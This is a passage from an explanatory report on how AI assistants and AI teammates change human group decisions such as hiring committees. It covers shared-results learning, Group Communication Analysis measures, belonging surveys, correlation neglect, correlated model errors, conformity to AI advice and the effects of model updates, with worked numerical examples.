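entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of hires that went to each group. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of groups that would produce the same entropy if managers hired from them equally, which is easier to picture. With ten equally good groups, the reported figures convert roughly as follows.

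| | Managers working alone | Managers sharing results |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian programs, 1,000 rounds | 9.6 groups | 7.5 groups |
| GPT-4o agents, 200 rounds | 7.6 groups | 2.3 groups |
| People, 50 rounds | 8.5 groups | 3.0 groups |

Language-model agents that shared results made about 80% of their hires from a single group. When people shared results, one group received more than half of the final round's hires in over 78% of trials. A later version of the study, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, added hiring professionals and found the same pattern.

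The programs are the best evidence that sharing results can concentrate hires without social pressure, since they had no wish to belong and no fear of disagreeing. The evidence from people is less clear. Some participants said they had followed others' lead, and one said that everyone else's choice had helped to "solidify" their own. People who share results concentrate their hires partly because they all see the same lucky early results, and perhaps partly because they imitate each other. Showing some participants the others' results, but not how many managers chose each group, would help separate these causes.

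Gao and Bai show how a group can agree early and drop its alternatives without pressure, but not how this leads to the kind of disaster that Janis studied. In their experiments, managers who converged on a few equally good groups of candidates did not make worse hires, so the harm was to the candidates they had stopped considering. When one group of candidates was better, sharing raised total success by 2.1% for the programs, 4.75% for the GPT-4o agents and 17% for the people.

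How an evaluator reads the five indicators depends on which explanation applies. Members discuss few alternatives in both cases, but members under social pressure privately report doubts they never raised, while members who all learned from the same early evidence have no doubts to report. An anonymous channel or a friendlier meeting won't help the second kind of committee, which needs someone to try the options it has dropped. In Gao and Bai's simulations, strategies that explored more reduced the concentration but didn't remove it. In an earlier economic model, from *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020), unprejudiced employers likewise formed lasting false beliefs about groups of workers they rarely hired, and temporary affirmative action improved both equality and welfare.

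A company that feeds every committee's past results into one assistant connects its committees as Gao and Bai connected their managers. It can test the effect with several series of constructed hires. Half the committees get an assistant that draws on every committee's results, and the rest get one that draws only on that committee's own. In some series all the sources of candidates are equally good, and in others one is better. The company can then measure how much faster the connected committees find the better source, and how many good sources they abandon after a few unlucky hires.

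## Measuring how the people on the team talk to each other

When a committee member raises a doubt about a candidate, the AI may answer immediately and at length, and her colleagues may then say nothing about her doubt. Counts of facts, effort and objections would include her contribution but would not show that no other person responded to it. An AI can therefore reduce how much people build on each other's ideas without changing what each person contributes. Evaluators have to measure this separately, by identifying which messages respond to which.

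### How Group Communication Analysis works

Researchers can trace responses by hand in a few short meetings. For more meetings, *Group Communication Analysis* (Dowell, Nixon and Graesser, 2018) introduces an automatic method that works on any written or transcribed conversation.

The method first turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the message is about. Dowell and colleagues used latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each of a large set of texts and compresses the counts into a vector of a few hundred numbers for each word. Words that appear in similar texts get similar vectors. A message's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, with little weight given to words such as "the" and "of".

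The next step is to compare pairs of messages:

similarity = (vector 1 · vector 2) / (length of vector 1 × length of vector 2)

Two messages with the same content score 1, and two with nothing in common score about 0. The method then sorts the pairs by who wrote each message and how far apart the messages were, which is called the lag. The lag is 1 if Ben writes straight after Ana, and 2 if one message comes between theirs. To calculate Ben's responsivity to Ana, the method averages the similarity between his messages and her earlier ones at each lag, then averages the results over all lags up to a chosen limit.

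Six measures follow for each member:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Participation | Member's share of all messages − 1 / number of members |
| Responsivity | Average of the member's responsivity to each of the others |
| Social impact | Average of the others' responsivity to the member |
| Internal cohesion | Average similarity of the member's messages to their own earlier ones |
| Newness | New content / (new content + content already given), averaged over messages |
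| Density | Length of a message's vector / number of words, averaged over messages |

The method calculates newness by splitting each message's vector into a combination of earlier vectors (content already given) and a remainder (new content).

An invented exchange shows how the scores work with only three dimensions. Ana writes that one of a candidate's references was lukewarm. Ben adds that the same referee says the candidate has never managed anyone. The AI sums up both concerns. Ana then asks whether someone with such a reference is worth the salary this candidate wants.

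| Message | References | Management | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ana) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (Ben) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 (AI) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 (Ana) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

Each vector has length 1, so the similarity of two messages is the sum of the products of their entries. Ana's second message has a similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to Ben's and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the AI's, so her responsivity is 0.56. Its similarity to her own first message is 0.8, which is her internal cohesion. The AI's message has a similarity of 0.96 to Ben's. Ben's social impact is the average of 0.96 and 0.48, or 0.72. (These figures use only the lags that occur. The published formula counts empty lags as zero, so with a limit of three lags each score would be a third as large.)

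Ana sent two of the four messages, so her participation is 2/4 − 1/3 = 0.17, and Ben's and the AI's are each −0.08. Ben's message has a newness of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57. The AI's message has a newness of 0 because it only recombines what Ana and Ben had written. If Ben used 10 words and the AI 20, their densities are 0.10 and 0.05.

Ben's social impact looks high at 0.72, but most of it comes from the AI repeating him. Ana never took up his point about management, and the similarity of 0.48 comes only from both of them mentioning the reference. An evaluator should therefore calculate responsivity between the people separately from responsivity to the AI, and read some of the messages behind the scores.

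### An AI that talked more than anyone

Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine used these measures in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026). SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. Eighty undergraduates had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers up a mountain for a stranded climber. Midway, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Sixteen teams had two students and an AI teammate (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model), and 17 teams had three students.

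The AI participated the most in all 16 of its teams, yet its messages contained less new content and were less dense than the students'. Students in these teams had an average responsivity of 0.065, compared with 0.098 in the all-human teams, and their social impact was 0.068, compared with 0.099. The newness, density and internal cohesion of students' messages did not differ significantly between the two kinds of team. Each student's contributions had apparently changed little, but the others responded to them less.

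Students with an AI teammate also had lower participation scores, but under the standard formula this had to happen because the AI dominated the conversation. A team's participation scores always add up to zero, so if the AI sends more than its share of messages, the students must on average score below zero.

The drop in responsivity is more informative, although it also depends on the calculation. SmarterArticles describes it as a drop in how much the students responded to each other, but the standard formula averages each student's responsivity to the other student and to the AI. The average of 0.065 could therefore also mean that students responded to each other as much as ever (0.098) and hardly at all to the AI (0.032). This is less likely because the AI's social impact did not differ significantly from the students'. If the AI's was also about 0.068, the students' responsivity to each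 other was about 0.062.

An AI that posts often can also lower the score without changing how closely the students read each other's messages. If it replies to every message, the two students' messages are always an even number of places apart, so every odd lag is empty and counts as zero. This roughly halves the students' measured responsivity to each other. An evaluator can avoid the problem by averaging only over lags that occur.

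The largest limitation is that the AI teams had two humans and the others had three, so having one fewer person could explain part of the drop. The consultant Scott Graffius raises this and other objections in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026). The study tested one AI with one fixed personality, and only three of the students who worked with it were men. Gender could affect responsivity, but this imbalance doesn't readily explain the drop. *Greater than the sum of its parts* (Cavazos and Nixon, 2024) describes earlier research in which women had higher responsivity in majority-female groups and men had higher responsivity when more women were present, a pattern that would tend to raise responsivity in mostly female teams.

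### An earlier study without the drop

The same research group had found no such drop in a larger experiment. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), 74 teams imagined a crash landing and ranked 15 salvaged items by their importance for survival. Half of the teams had three students, and the other half had two students and a GPT-4 teammate. The table compares average scores.

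| | AI | Students with AI | Students without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Internal cohesion | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Newness | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Density | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Responsivity | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.08 |
| Social impact | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Here too the AI talked the most and repeated itself. It proposed strategies, set priorities and kept asking for agreement, while students often gave short replies. Once the students worked out which teammate was the AI, they increasingly treated it as a "secretary" and asked it to read back the list or confirm a judgment. It was not as good at picking up on tone. For example, when one student praised the team's work as "fire", the AI took the word literally and explained that fire can't burn on the moon.

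Students' responsivity was slightly higher with the AI than without it, though chance could explain the difference. The tests used students rather than teams as the unit of analysis, which if anything makes an effect easier to find.

The two experiments used different models and tasks. The ranking task may have hidden a loss of attention, because everyone had to keep naming the same 15 items, which makes messages similar even when people aren't listening. The moral dilemma let people raise more points that others could ignore. But the larger study found no drop, so it is still uncertain whether an AI teammate usually makes people respond less to each other.

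An AI may also reduce how much people talk. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, where a human expert secretly played the AI, teams with the supposed AI talked less often and more briefly than all-human teams, and the supposed AI talked more than its teammates. No language model took part, so a model's style can't explain these results. However, the study measured the amount of talk, and people can talk less and still listen to each other.

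### When people pick up the AI's words

An AI can also change the words people use with each other, which can affect any measure based on similar wording. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) tested this in two experiments.

In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT-4o to answer five customer complaints. The researchers had instructed the model to be warm with half of them and formal with the rest. The warm version often used words like "sorry", and the formal one often used words like "regarding". Each participant then discussed the task for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used.

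People who discuss the same complaints will share many words anyway, so the researchers compared each participant's speech with what their own AI had written and with what the other version had written for somebody else. Each utterance shared an average of 3.00 words with the text from the participant's own AI and 2.79 with the text from the other version. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, at about one extra word in every five utterances. Participants were speaking to an interviewer, so the experiment doesn't show that the words would spread among colleagues.

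The second experiment did use teams, with twenty groups of three or four people solving a puzzle by video call while a voice assistant played recorded messages. After the assistant named one of the puzzle's main features, the share of mentions using the assistant's term rose by an average of 6 percentage points compared with features it hadn't just named. The rise was largest, at 15 points, when the assistant gave useful hints in a human-sounding voice. Teams that got useless messages adopted its terms only for minor features. Most participants (77%) did not regard the assistant as part of their team, so people can adopt an AI's words without seeing it as a teammate.

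Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, so two people can use similar words one after the other because both are responding to the AI. Group Communication Analysis would count this as responsivity between them.

### Whether similar wording means that people are listening

The score can be too high or too low. "Her management experience is enough" and "her management experience is not enough" get nearly the same vector, because the method ignores word order and gives little weight to "not". This is reasonable if the evaluator wants to measure attention, since people who disagree may be listening closely. But "why?" gets a low score because it has almost no similarity to any other statement, even though it may be the most attentive reply in a meeting.

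One way to correct for shared vocabulary is to compare each reply with two sets of a colleague's messages:

adjusted responsivity = similarity to the colleague's recent messages − similarity to the same colleague's messages from other parts of the meeting

Words that both people use throughout the meeting raise both similarities, so subtracting one from the other cancels their effect. Suppose the two similarities are 0.10 and 0.06 in teams without AI, and 0.12 and 0.11 in teams with it. The ordinary score, which is the first similarity alone, rises from 0.10 to 0.12, while the adjusted score, which subtracts the second, falls from 0.04 to 0.01. In this example, the members of teams with AI sound more alike but respond less to what a colleague has just said.

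This correction doesn't help when the AI has just changed the subject for everyone. In that case, someone has to read a sample of the transcripts and mark whether each human message answers, questions or builds on another person's point, responds only to the AI, or does neither. Two people should mark the same part of the sample so that the evaluator can check how well they agree. If the automatic scores match the human judgments equally well in teams with and without AI, the evaluator can use those scores for the remaining transcripts.

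Whether lower responsivity harms decisions is a separate question. Dowell and colleagues tested their method against group performance, but they defined performance as the proportion of talk that stayed on topic, and a committee can stay on topic and still choose the wrong candidate. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which shared routines for getting the task done predicted how well groups performed, but indiscriminate matching of words did not. Ju and Aral note that communication predicts team performance, but that the strength of the link depends on the task and on who is in the team.

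It may even be efficient for people to respond to each other less. If the AI has already answered a factual question correctly, a colleague doesn't need to answer it again. The drop in responses matters when a colleague would have noticed something the AI missed. An evaluator can test for this with a hidden-profile task in which one member has a decisive fact that the AI doesn't know.

The evaluator can test whether the AI's dominance is the cause by varying how much the AI talks. Some teams, chosen at random, get an AI that can send at most a tenth of the messages, and the others get the same AI with a limit of half. If teams with the quieter AI have higher responsivity and make more correct decisions, there is a strong case for limiting the AI. If only responsivity is higher, the employer may still prefer the quieter AI but shouldn't expect better decisions. The Irvine mountain rescue experiment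 couldn't answer this question because, as Graffius points out, it didn't vary how much the AI talked and had no strong measure of decision quality.

### What questionnaires on belonging and safety add

Members' impressions are a poor guide to whether their group reasoned well, but they are the most direct evidence of whether people felt heard. A transcript may show that two colleagues replied to a junior member but not that she found their replies dismissive. Someone who feels ignored may not raise doubts in later meetings.

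Belonging questionnaires measure how valued, accepted and connected people feel. SmarterArticles reports that in the mountain-rescue experiment, belonging averaged 4.58 with the AI and 5.27 without it. The difference was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. Students with the AI also felt more strongly that voice and influence were shared unequally. The more an AI dominated its team's conversation, the less valued the students felt, with a correlation of −0.52. With only 16 teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.8.

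Psychological safety is the shared belief that a team is safe for taking interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or contradicting the chair. Because the belief is supposed to be shared, an evaluator should look at individual answers as well as the team's average. Three members who rate their safety at 6, 5 and 1 have the same average as three who all answer 4, but the first team has one member who is afraid to speak.

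When one member of the team is an AI, a person asked whether "my teammates" value her ideas may be thinking of her colleagues, the AI or both, so the evaluator should ask about the people and the AI separately. This is harder if members don't know which teammate is the AI, as in *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration*, which studied how undetected AI personas affected teams, including their psychological safety. Members can instead rate each teammate by nickname and say at the end which one they thought was an AI. The evaluator can then separate their feelings about the people from their feelings about the AI without revealing which teammate is the AI.

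Answers may also change over time. In *Out of sync*, 17 student teams worked with an AI teammate in weekly sessions over five weeks. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the software limited it to about 30% of the turns. In nine teams it challenged quick agreement, and in eight it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged overlooked ideas. Students rated the encouraging version less helpful than the challenging one in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". But students who worked with the encouraging version also rated how well their team combined ideas, built on them and handled disagreement, and these ratings were lower than the other teams' at the start and higher by the end.

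An evaluator who stopped after the first session would have reached the opposite conclusion about the two versions. But the low start is hard to interpret because the researchers revised both versions after that session. All the teams had an AI, so the study can't show whether either version was better than having no AI.

Team spirit can rise even when the AI isn't helpful. Teams that found their AI less helpful tended to improve more in their ratings of collaboration (a correlation of 0.64), and Nixon and colleagues suggest that they may have bonded while coping with it. Riedl and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the puzzle experiment. Teams with a useless, robotic-sounding assistant showed the strongest cohesion, judged by their use of pronouns such as "we", though that result comes from only five teams. If members feel a stronger sense of belonging after an AI joins, the evaluator should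 ask what brought them closer, since they may have bonded by complaining about the AI.

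## Which findings about human groups fail when one member is an AI

Researchers who study human groups assume that members judge separately, want their colleagues' respect, know roughly as much as each other and stay the same people from week to week. An AI may meet none of these assumptions. Many findings still hold because they depend only on the human members, but an evaluator has to check the assumptions one at a time.

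### Whether agreement is still evidence

If two colleagues both prefer candidate A, their agreement is much stronger evidence when they read different documents than when they read the same reference letter. When an AI summarises files the committee has already read, its opinion often adds little, but people can easily mistake it for new evidence.

Suppose a committee member has a reference letter that favours A and an interview that favours B. Letters like this one point to the better candidate 75% of the time, which gives odds of 3 to 1 for A. Interviews do so 80% of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 1 for B. If the letter and the interview are independent, the combined odds are 4 to 3 for B, so B has a 57% chance of being better. An AI then reads the same letter and recommends A. If the member treats this recommendation as independent evidence, she counts the letter twice and gets odds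 of 3 × 3 to 4, or 9 to 4, for A. She is then 69% sure that A is better, when the chance is still 43%.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of it. A person and an AI each hold a number of cues, or pieces of evidence, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If she ignores the overlap completely and doesn't discount the AI's evidence, her accuracy is

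accuracy = Φ((h + a) / √(2 × (h + a + 2 × a × overlap)))

Here h and a are the amounts of evidence that the human and the AI hold, and Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) turns the result into a probability. The term 2 × a × overlap is the penalty for double-counting. With h = 1 and an overlap of 90%, the formula gives these figures:

| AI's evidence compared with the person's | AI alone | Person with AI |
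|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| 29% | 64.8% | 75.1% |
| 80% | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| 100% | 76.0% | 76.6% |

Improving the AI therefore makes this person worse only while the AI is still weak. Once it has more than 29% as much evidence as she has, each improvement helps her, although she doesn't get back to where she started until it reaches 80%. The loss is also small, at most about 1.4 percentage points under the formula even with complete overlap, unless she gives the AI's evidence extra weight.

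In the paper's model, a person who ignores the overlap completely can do worse than she would alone, but she then still does better than the AI. MIT's news report on the study, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), made the result sound more alarming. Zewe wrote that with high overlap and strong neglect, the team does worse than either the person or the AI would alone, and that a more capable AI makes this worse.

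Kong and colleagues also applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with GPT-4o or a small model, Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with AI. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and people gave the AI's evidence about 0.285 of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, the AI can do harm only if the overlap exceeds 1 − 0.285/2 = 86%. The data also ruled out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely. The model therefore shows that the danger exists in theory, but in the one dataset they tested, people's main mistake was to trust the AI too little.

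Overlap varied by subject, from about 20% in mathematics to almost nothing in moral reasoning. A hiring committee could be more exposed, because overlap should be far higher when the AI and the members read the same files. A better model may not help. If it draws its cues at random from those files, the expected overlap equals the share of the cues that a member already has, so a member who has taken in 80% of what the files contain already has about 80% of whatever the AI finds.

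*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same idea, splits the effect of advice into the value of its new information minus the loss from using the advice badly. An evaluator can separate these by varying what the AI reads. In half the cases, the AI sees only documents that the member has read, and in the other half only documents that she hasn't. The evaluator picks cases so that the AI is equally accurate in both halves, and tells the member what the AI read. She should move less towards advice based on documents she has read, but she should still move somewhat, because a second reading can catch something she misread. If she moves just as far in both halves, she is probably counting the same evidence twice.

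### When every member asks the same AI

Double-counting gets worse when several people consult one model and then compare notes. If three members are each right about a candidate 70% of the time, independently of one another, they all agree in 37% of cases (0.7³ + 0.3³) and are right in 93% of those. If all three instead adopt the view of an AI that is right 80% of the time, each member becomes more accurate, but they agree in every case and are right in only 80%. An employer who treats a unanimous vote as near-certain will then be wrong in 20% of unanimous cases, up from 7%.

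*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth when its members' errors are correlated:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Three members whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1 independent members, and at 0.9 they are equivalent to 1.1. Repeated answers from a single model are close to the second case. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two answers from the same small model on rough numerical estimates, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was 0.591. At that correlation, three members who each used a different model and simply repeated its answer would be equivalent to only 1.4 independent members, compared with 1.1 if they all used the same model.

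Larger models also seem to share errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the figures for people come from other research and because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus what happened. Under that definition, a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error the same way, even if they worked independently. Spiro also found no sign that people on a forecasting site had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

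Nobody seems to have measured this correlation in committees that share an AI. An evaluator can measure it from the answers members give privately after seeing the AI's output but before talking. For each pair of members, the evaluator correlates their errors across the constructed cases, then compares committees with and without the AI. With three or more candidates, a simpler check is to count how often two members who are both wrong pick the same wrong candidate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) applied this check to models. If there are four candidates and the three wrong ones are equally tempting, two members who err independently will pick the same wrong one a third of the time. If the figure is 80% with the AI, an employer could keep the AI from one member until she has voted.

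### Whether members want the AI's approval

Many problems in human groups depend on members caring what the others think. People work harder when a colleague can see their contribution, and may ease off if they think a colleague is doing less than a fair share. They hide disagreement to avoid disapproval. Most of Janis's pressures towards uniformity, such as self-censorship and accusations of disloyalty, also depend on members valuing someone else's good opinion.

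Some findings should still hold when one member of the group cares about nothing. A committee member may read less carefully because the AI will catch most errors anyway, and may follow its advice because it is usually right. A group can also drop good options early because everyone has learned from the same lucky results. The social findings, however, depend on whether people act as though the AI cares.

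The well-known "computers are social actors" theory, which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass developed in the 1990s, holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines, even while denying it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) lists experiments in which people were polite to computers and favoured those on their own team. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* describes one such experiment, in which sharing a team colour with a computer was enough to make people cooperate with it more.

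The theory's founding experiment has not held up well. In 1994 a computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them and displayed praise for its own teaching. Students then rated it more highly if they answered on the same computer (5.6) than on an identical one next door (4.5), as if out of politeness. Each condition had only ten students. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7.

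Heyselaar suggests that people treat machines socially only while the machines are new. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people now assume all computers are connected and were being polite to both computers. This remains possible because both new averages are close to that of the polite group in 1994. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will treat chatbots socially because chatbots are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. If novelty is the reason, today's results on AI teammates will become outdated as people get used to working with AI, even if the models stay the same.

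Studies of conformity suggest that people treat an AI's judgment as evidence but feel little need for its approval. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of students and a robot that gave a wrong answer in mathematics, reviews earlier work in which normative influence (the pressure to fit in) came mainly from humans, while informational influence (the use of others' answers as evidence) was about equally strong from computers, robots and humans. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, reached a similar conclusion by estimating how much weight people gave each source. Sixty Americans played an assistant physician choosing between two diagnoses. They saw one symptom and up to three diagnoses from supposed human or AI clinicians, and knew that each piece of evidence was right two-thirds of the time.

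A symptom, a human's diagnosis and an AI's diagnosis should each double the odds of the diagnosis they support. The estimated weights imply that people multiplied the odds by 2.7 for the symptom, 2.0 for the human's diagnosis and 1.8 for the AI's. Zhong and colleagues attribute the greater weight given to human advisers to normative influence, because human and AI advisers were equally accurate. But no real colleague was present to approve or disapprove, and participants may have doubted that the AI was as accurate as they had been told.

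In *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) found the opposite preference. They showed 354 people in South Korea the same four opinions, labelled with either human names or AI brands, and people moved further towards the opinions labelled as AI. Nobody had told participants that the sources were equally accurate, and the preference was clear only in judgments such as how many blue shapes an image contained, where people could reasonably expect a machine to do better. People who felt socially excluded conformed less to the AI, but their conformity to humans did not differ. People therefore don't seem to have been conforming to win the AI's acceptance, though the researchers measured exclusion with a questionnaire and can't show that it caused the difference.

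How much people conform to an AI might depend more on whether they count it as one of the group than on the fact that it isn't human. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 version of Asch's experiment in which 58% conformed publicly to a majority from their own group and 8% to a majority from another group. People might therefore conform more to an AI introduced as "your new colleague" than to the same AI introduced as software.

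An AI can also expose members to social pressure from other people. If it writes the minutes and the head of department reads them, members have good reason to care how their objections will look. An evaluator can locate the source of the pressure by testing four conditions, which vary whether colleagues can see a member's answer and whether the AI can. If members depart from their private answers only when colleagues can see what they say, the pressure comes from the colleagues. If they also do so when only the AI can see, the evaluator should ask them who they think will read its records.

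### Equal shares of knowledge, equal speed

Hidden profiles depend on each member knowing only some of the facts needed for the answer. If an AI member has every file, no fact is known to only one member.

The usual measure can then improve even if the people behave exactly as before. In the earlier example, three members raised 78% of the common facts and 40% of the unshared ones, a shared-information bias of 66%. If an AI joins them and mentions 90% of all facts, whatever the people do, the team raises 98% of the common facts and 94% of the unshared ones, and the bias almost disappears, at 51%. Evaluators should therefore calculate the bias only from the people's own contributions, excluding any made after the AI mentioned the fact.

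Researchers who study human groups assume that members compete to speak on roughly equal terms, but an AI's speed gives it an advantage. A person who types 40 words a minute needs two minutes to write an 80-word message, which a language model can post in seconds. By the time a junior member has phrased her doubt, the AI may have answered the question and the others may have moved on. Who spoke first and how soon the group agreed then partly depend on typing speed. To measure this effect, the evaluator can delay each AI message in half the committees for as long as a person would take to type it.

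When nobody in a human group can answer a question, the group learns that it needs more information. An AI that instantly answers everything removes that signal. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer or decline difficult questions. The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong. When the AI was available, people almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for its answer or it simply appeared. They were right about a third as often as people without the AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes restored only part of their caution.

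The fall in accuracy comes from the choice of questions and would be smaller in normal use. The loss of "I don't know" answers is more worrying for a committee, though the experiments tested individuals. An evaluator can include some cases where the files don't contain enough to decide, offer "we need more information" as an answer, and count how often committees with and without the AI give it.

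### When the model changes

Members of a human group learn over time who is careful and who exaggerates. An AI supplier can replace the model overnight, and what the team learned about the old model may be wrong about the new one. Amin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the team using it less accurate.

An invented case shows how this can happen. In every 100 summaries, the old model makes six mistakes, all in dates. Members know this, check the dates and catch 80% of the mistakes, so 1.2 get through. The new model makes three mistakes, one in a date and two in descriptions of previous jobs, which nobody checks, so 2.2 get through. A test of the model alone would show half as many errors, even though nearly twice as many now reach the committee's decision.

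The same turnover affects the research. These are the systems behind the main experiments:

| What gave the answers or advice | Experiments |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Zercher and colleagues (choosing a pilot); Chiang and colleagues (devil's advocate) |
| GPT-4 | The Procter & Gamble experiment; Choi and colleagues (survival ranking) |
| GPT-4o | Alsobay and colleagues (host city); Ju and Aral (advertisements); Weidmann and colleagues (leadership); Lee, Hwang and colleagues (juniors and seniors) |
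| GPT-5 | Córdova and colleagues (faculty post) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | The Irvine mountain rescue |
| Scripts, recordings or simple statistical models | Cymek and colleagues (circuit boards); Natali and colleagues (logic puzzles); Tsuchiya and Baba (panels of advisers); Venerina and colleagues (moral dilemmas) |

Newer models have overtaken all the language models in the table. Results that depend on how good the AI is go out of date fastest. For example, the finding that 68% of teams chose the right pilot with GPT-3.5 does little to predict how a team would do today. An effect could even reverse if a better AI facilitator stopped repeating itself or a better AI adviser made fewer mistakes for people to catch.

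Experiments with scripted advice use no AI model that could go out of date. Their findings can still become outdated, because they measure how people respond to a machine with a given record of accuracy, and that response changes as people gain experience with AI. Procedures based on human habits, such as recording a private answer before anyone sees advice, should last longest.

An employer can't repeat a full study for every update, but an evaluator can run each new version of the AI on a fixed set of constructed cases and record which kinds of mistake it makes, how much it writes and how easily it changes its answer when challenged. If these hardly change, the earlier results with people probably still apply. If the mistakes move to a part of the work that members don't check, the employer should test the committee again, with some teams using the old version and some using the new.

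### What "my team" means

When members rate a statement such as "my team values my ideas", the average can be distorted if they have different teammates in mind. Suppose three members would each rate their human colleagues 6 out of 7 and the AI 3. One thinks only of the people and answers 6. Another averages her two colleagues and the AI and answers 5. The third has just argued with the AI, thinks only of it, and answers 3. Their average is 4.7. Without the AI it would be 6, even though the members feel the same about each other in both cases.

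Asking about the people and the AI separately avoids most of this. For scales that an evaluator wants to keep intact, there is a statistical check called measurement invariance. It treats each answer as

answer = starting level + sensitivity × true attitude + error

and tests whether an item's starting level and sensitivity are the same in teams with and without AI. If "my team values my ideas" has a lower starting level in teams with AI, people with the same attitude give lower answers, and the averages aren't comparable. The test needs several items per attitude and usually hundreds of respondents, so in a small study it is more practical to ask members whom they had in mind.

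The word "teammate" causes a related confusion. A November 2026 summary of a conference paper, RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?*, distinguishes an AI's abilities from how people experience it and from the responsibilities it should have. An AI that coordinates work well may still feel like software to all its users, and people's answers to a questionnaire about their experience don't determine whether it should have a vote.

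A team does not gain a property just because its AI member has it. A supplier may give its assistant a memory of every past meeting and a list of who knows what, but the team's shared memory has improved only if members take their questions to the right colleague more often. To show that the team has become more capable, an evaluator would also need to find better results on a range of tasks. Evaluators should therefore look for each claimed benefit in what the team does, then switch the feature off for some teams and see whether the benefit goes away.

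### Limits that were there before AI

Some weaknesses of this research are unrelated to AI. Most experiments on human groups used strangers who met once and solved a problem with a known answer. Franzen and Mader note that many repetitions of Asch's experiment relied on American students. If a laboratory finding fails in an established hiring committee with an AI, the evaluator should check whether it also fails in one without an AI before attributing the failure to the AI.

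Some limits remain even when a study compares groups of strangers with and without an AI. Strangers know nothing about each other's judgment but usually have an opinion about chatbots, so the AI may influence them more than it would influence old colleagues. A single meeting shows only people's first reaction to a new tool. And a task with a known answer leaves out the part of a decision like hiring that depends on what the employer values, where the AI's advice can't be right or wrong in the same way.

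In the table below, "unsupported" means there is no good evidence that the finding applies to an AI member, which is a weaker claim than saying there is evidence that it doesn't.

| Finding about human groups | What it assumes | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among members is a sign that they are right | Members make different mistakes | Unsupported when all consult one AI | Repeated answers from one model share most errors; no direct test in committees |
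| Groups discuss common facts more than unshared ones | Each member knows only part | Carries over with changes | An AI with every file can hide the bias, so count people's own facts |
| People put in less effort when others share the work | Effort matters less, or nobody can evaluate it | Carries over with changes | People missed more defects after a robot's inspection; evidence with language models is thin |
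| People follow others because their judgment is evidence | The others are often right | Carries over | Zhong and colleagues found similar informational influence from humans and AI, though they could rule out only a large difference |
| People go along with a member to win that member's approval | The member's opinion of them matters | Unsupported for the AI; still applies between people | Spoken and written answers differed 56% of the time with six humans and under 3% with an AI, in Venerina and colleagues' experiment |
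| One dissenter weakens a majority | People take the dissent seriously | Carries over with changes | A dissenting AI reduced switching on two of three tasks in Tsuchiya and Baba's study, by less than in Asch's |
| Close-knit groups are prone to groupthink | Members value belonging | Unsupported | The evidence was already poor for groups of people |
| Groups drop options too early when they share results | Members learn from the same evidence | Carries over | Programs, GPT-4o agents and people all did so, though in separate groups |
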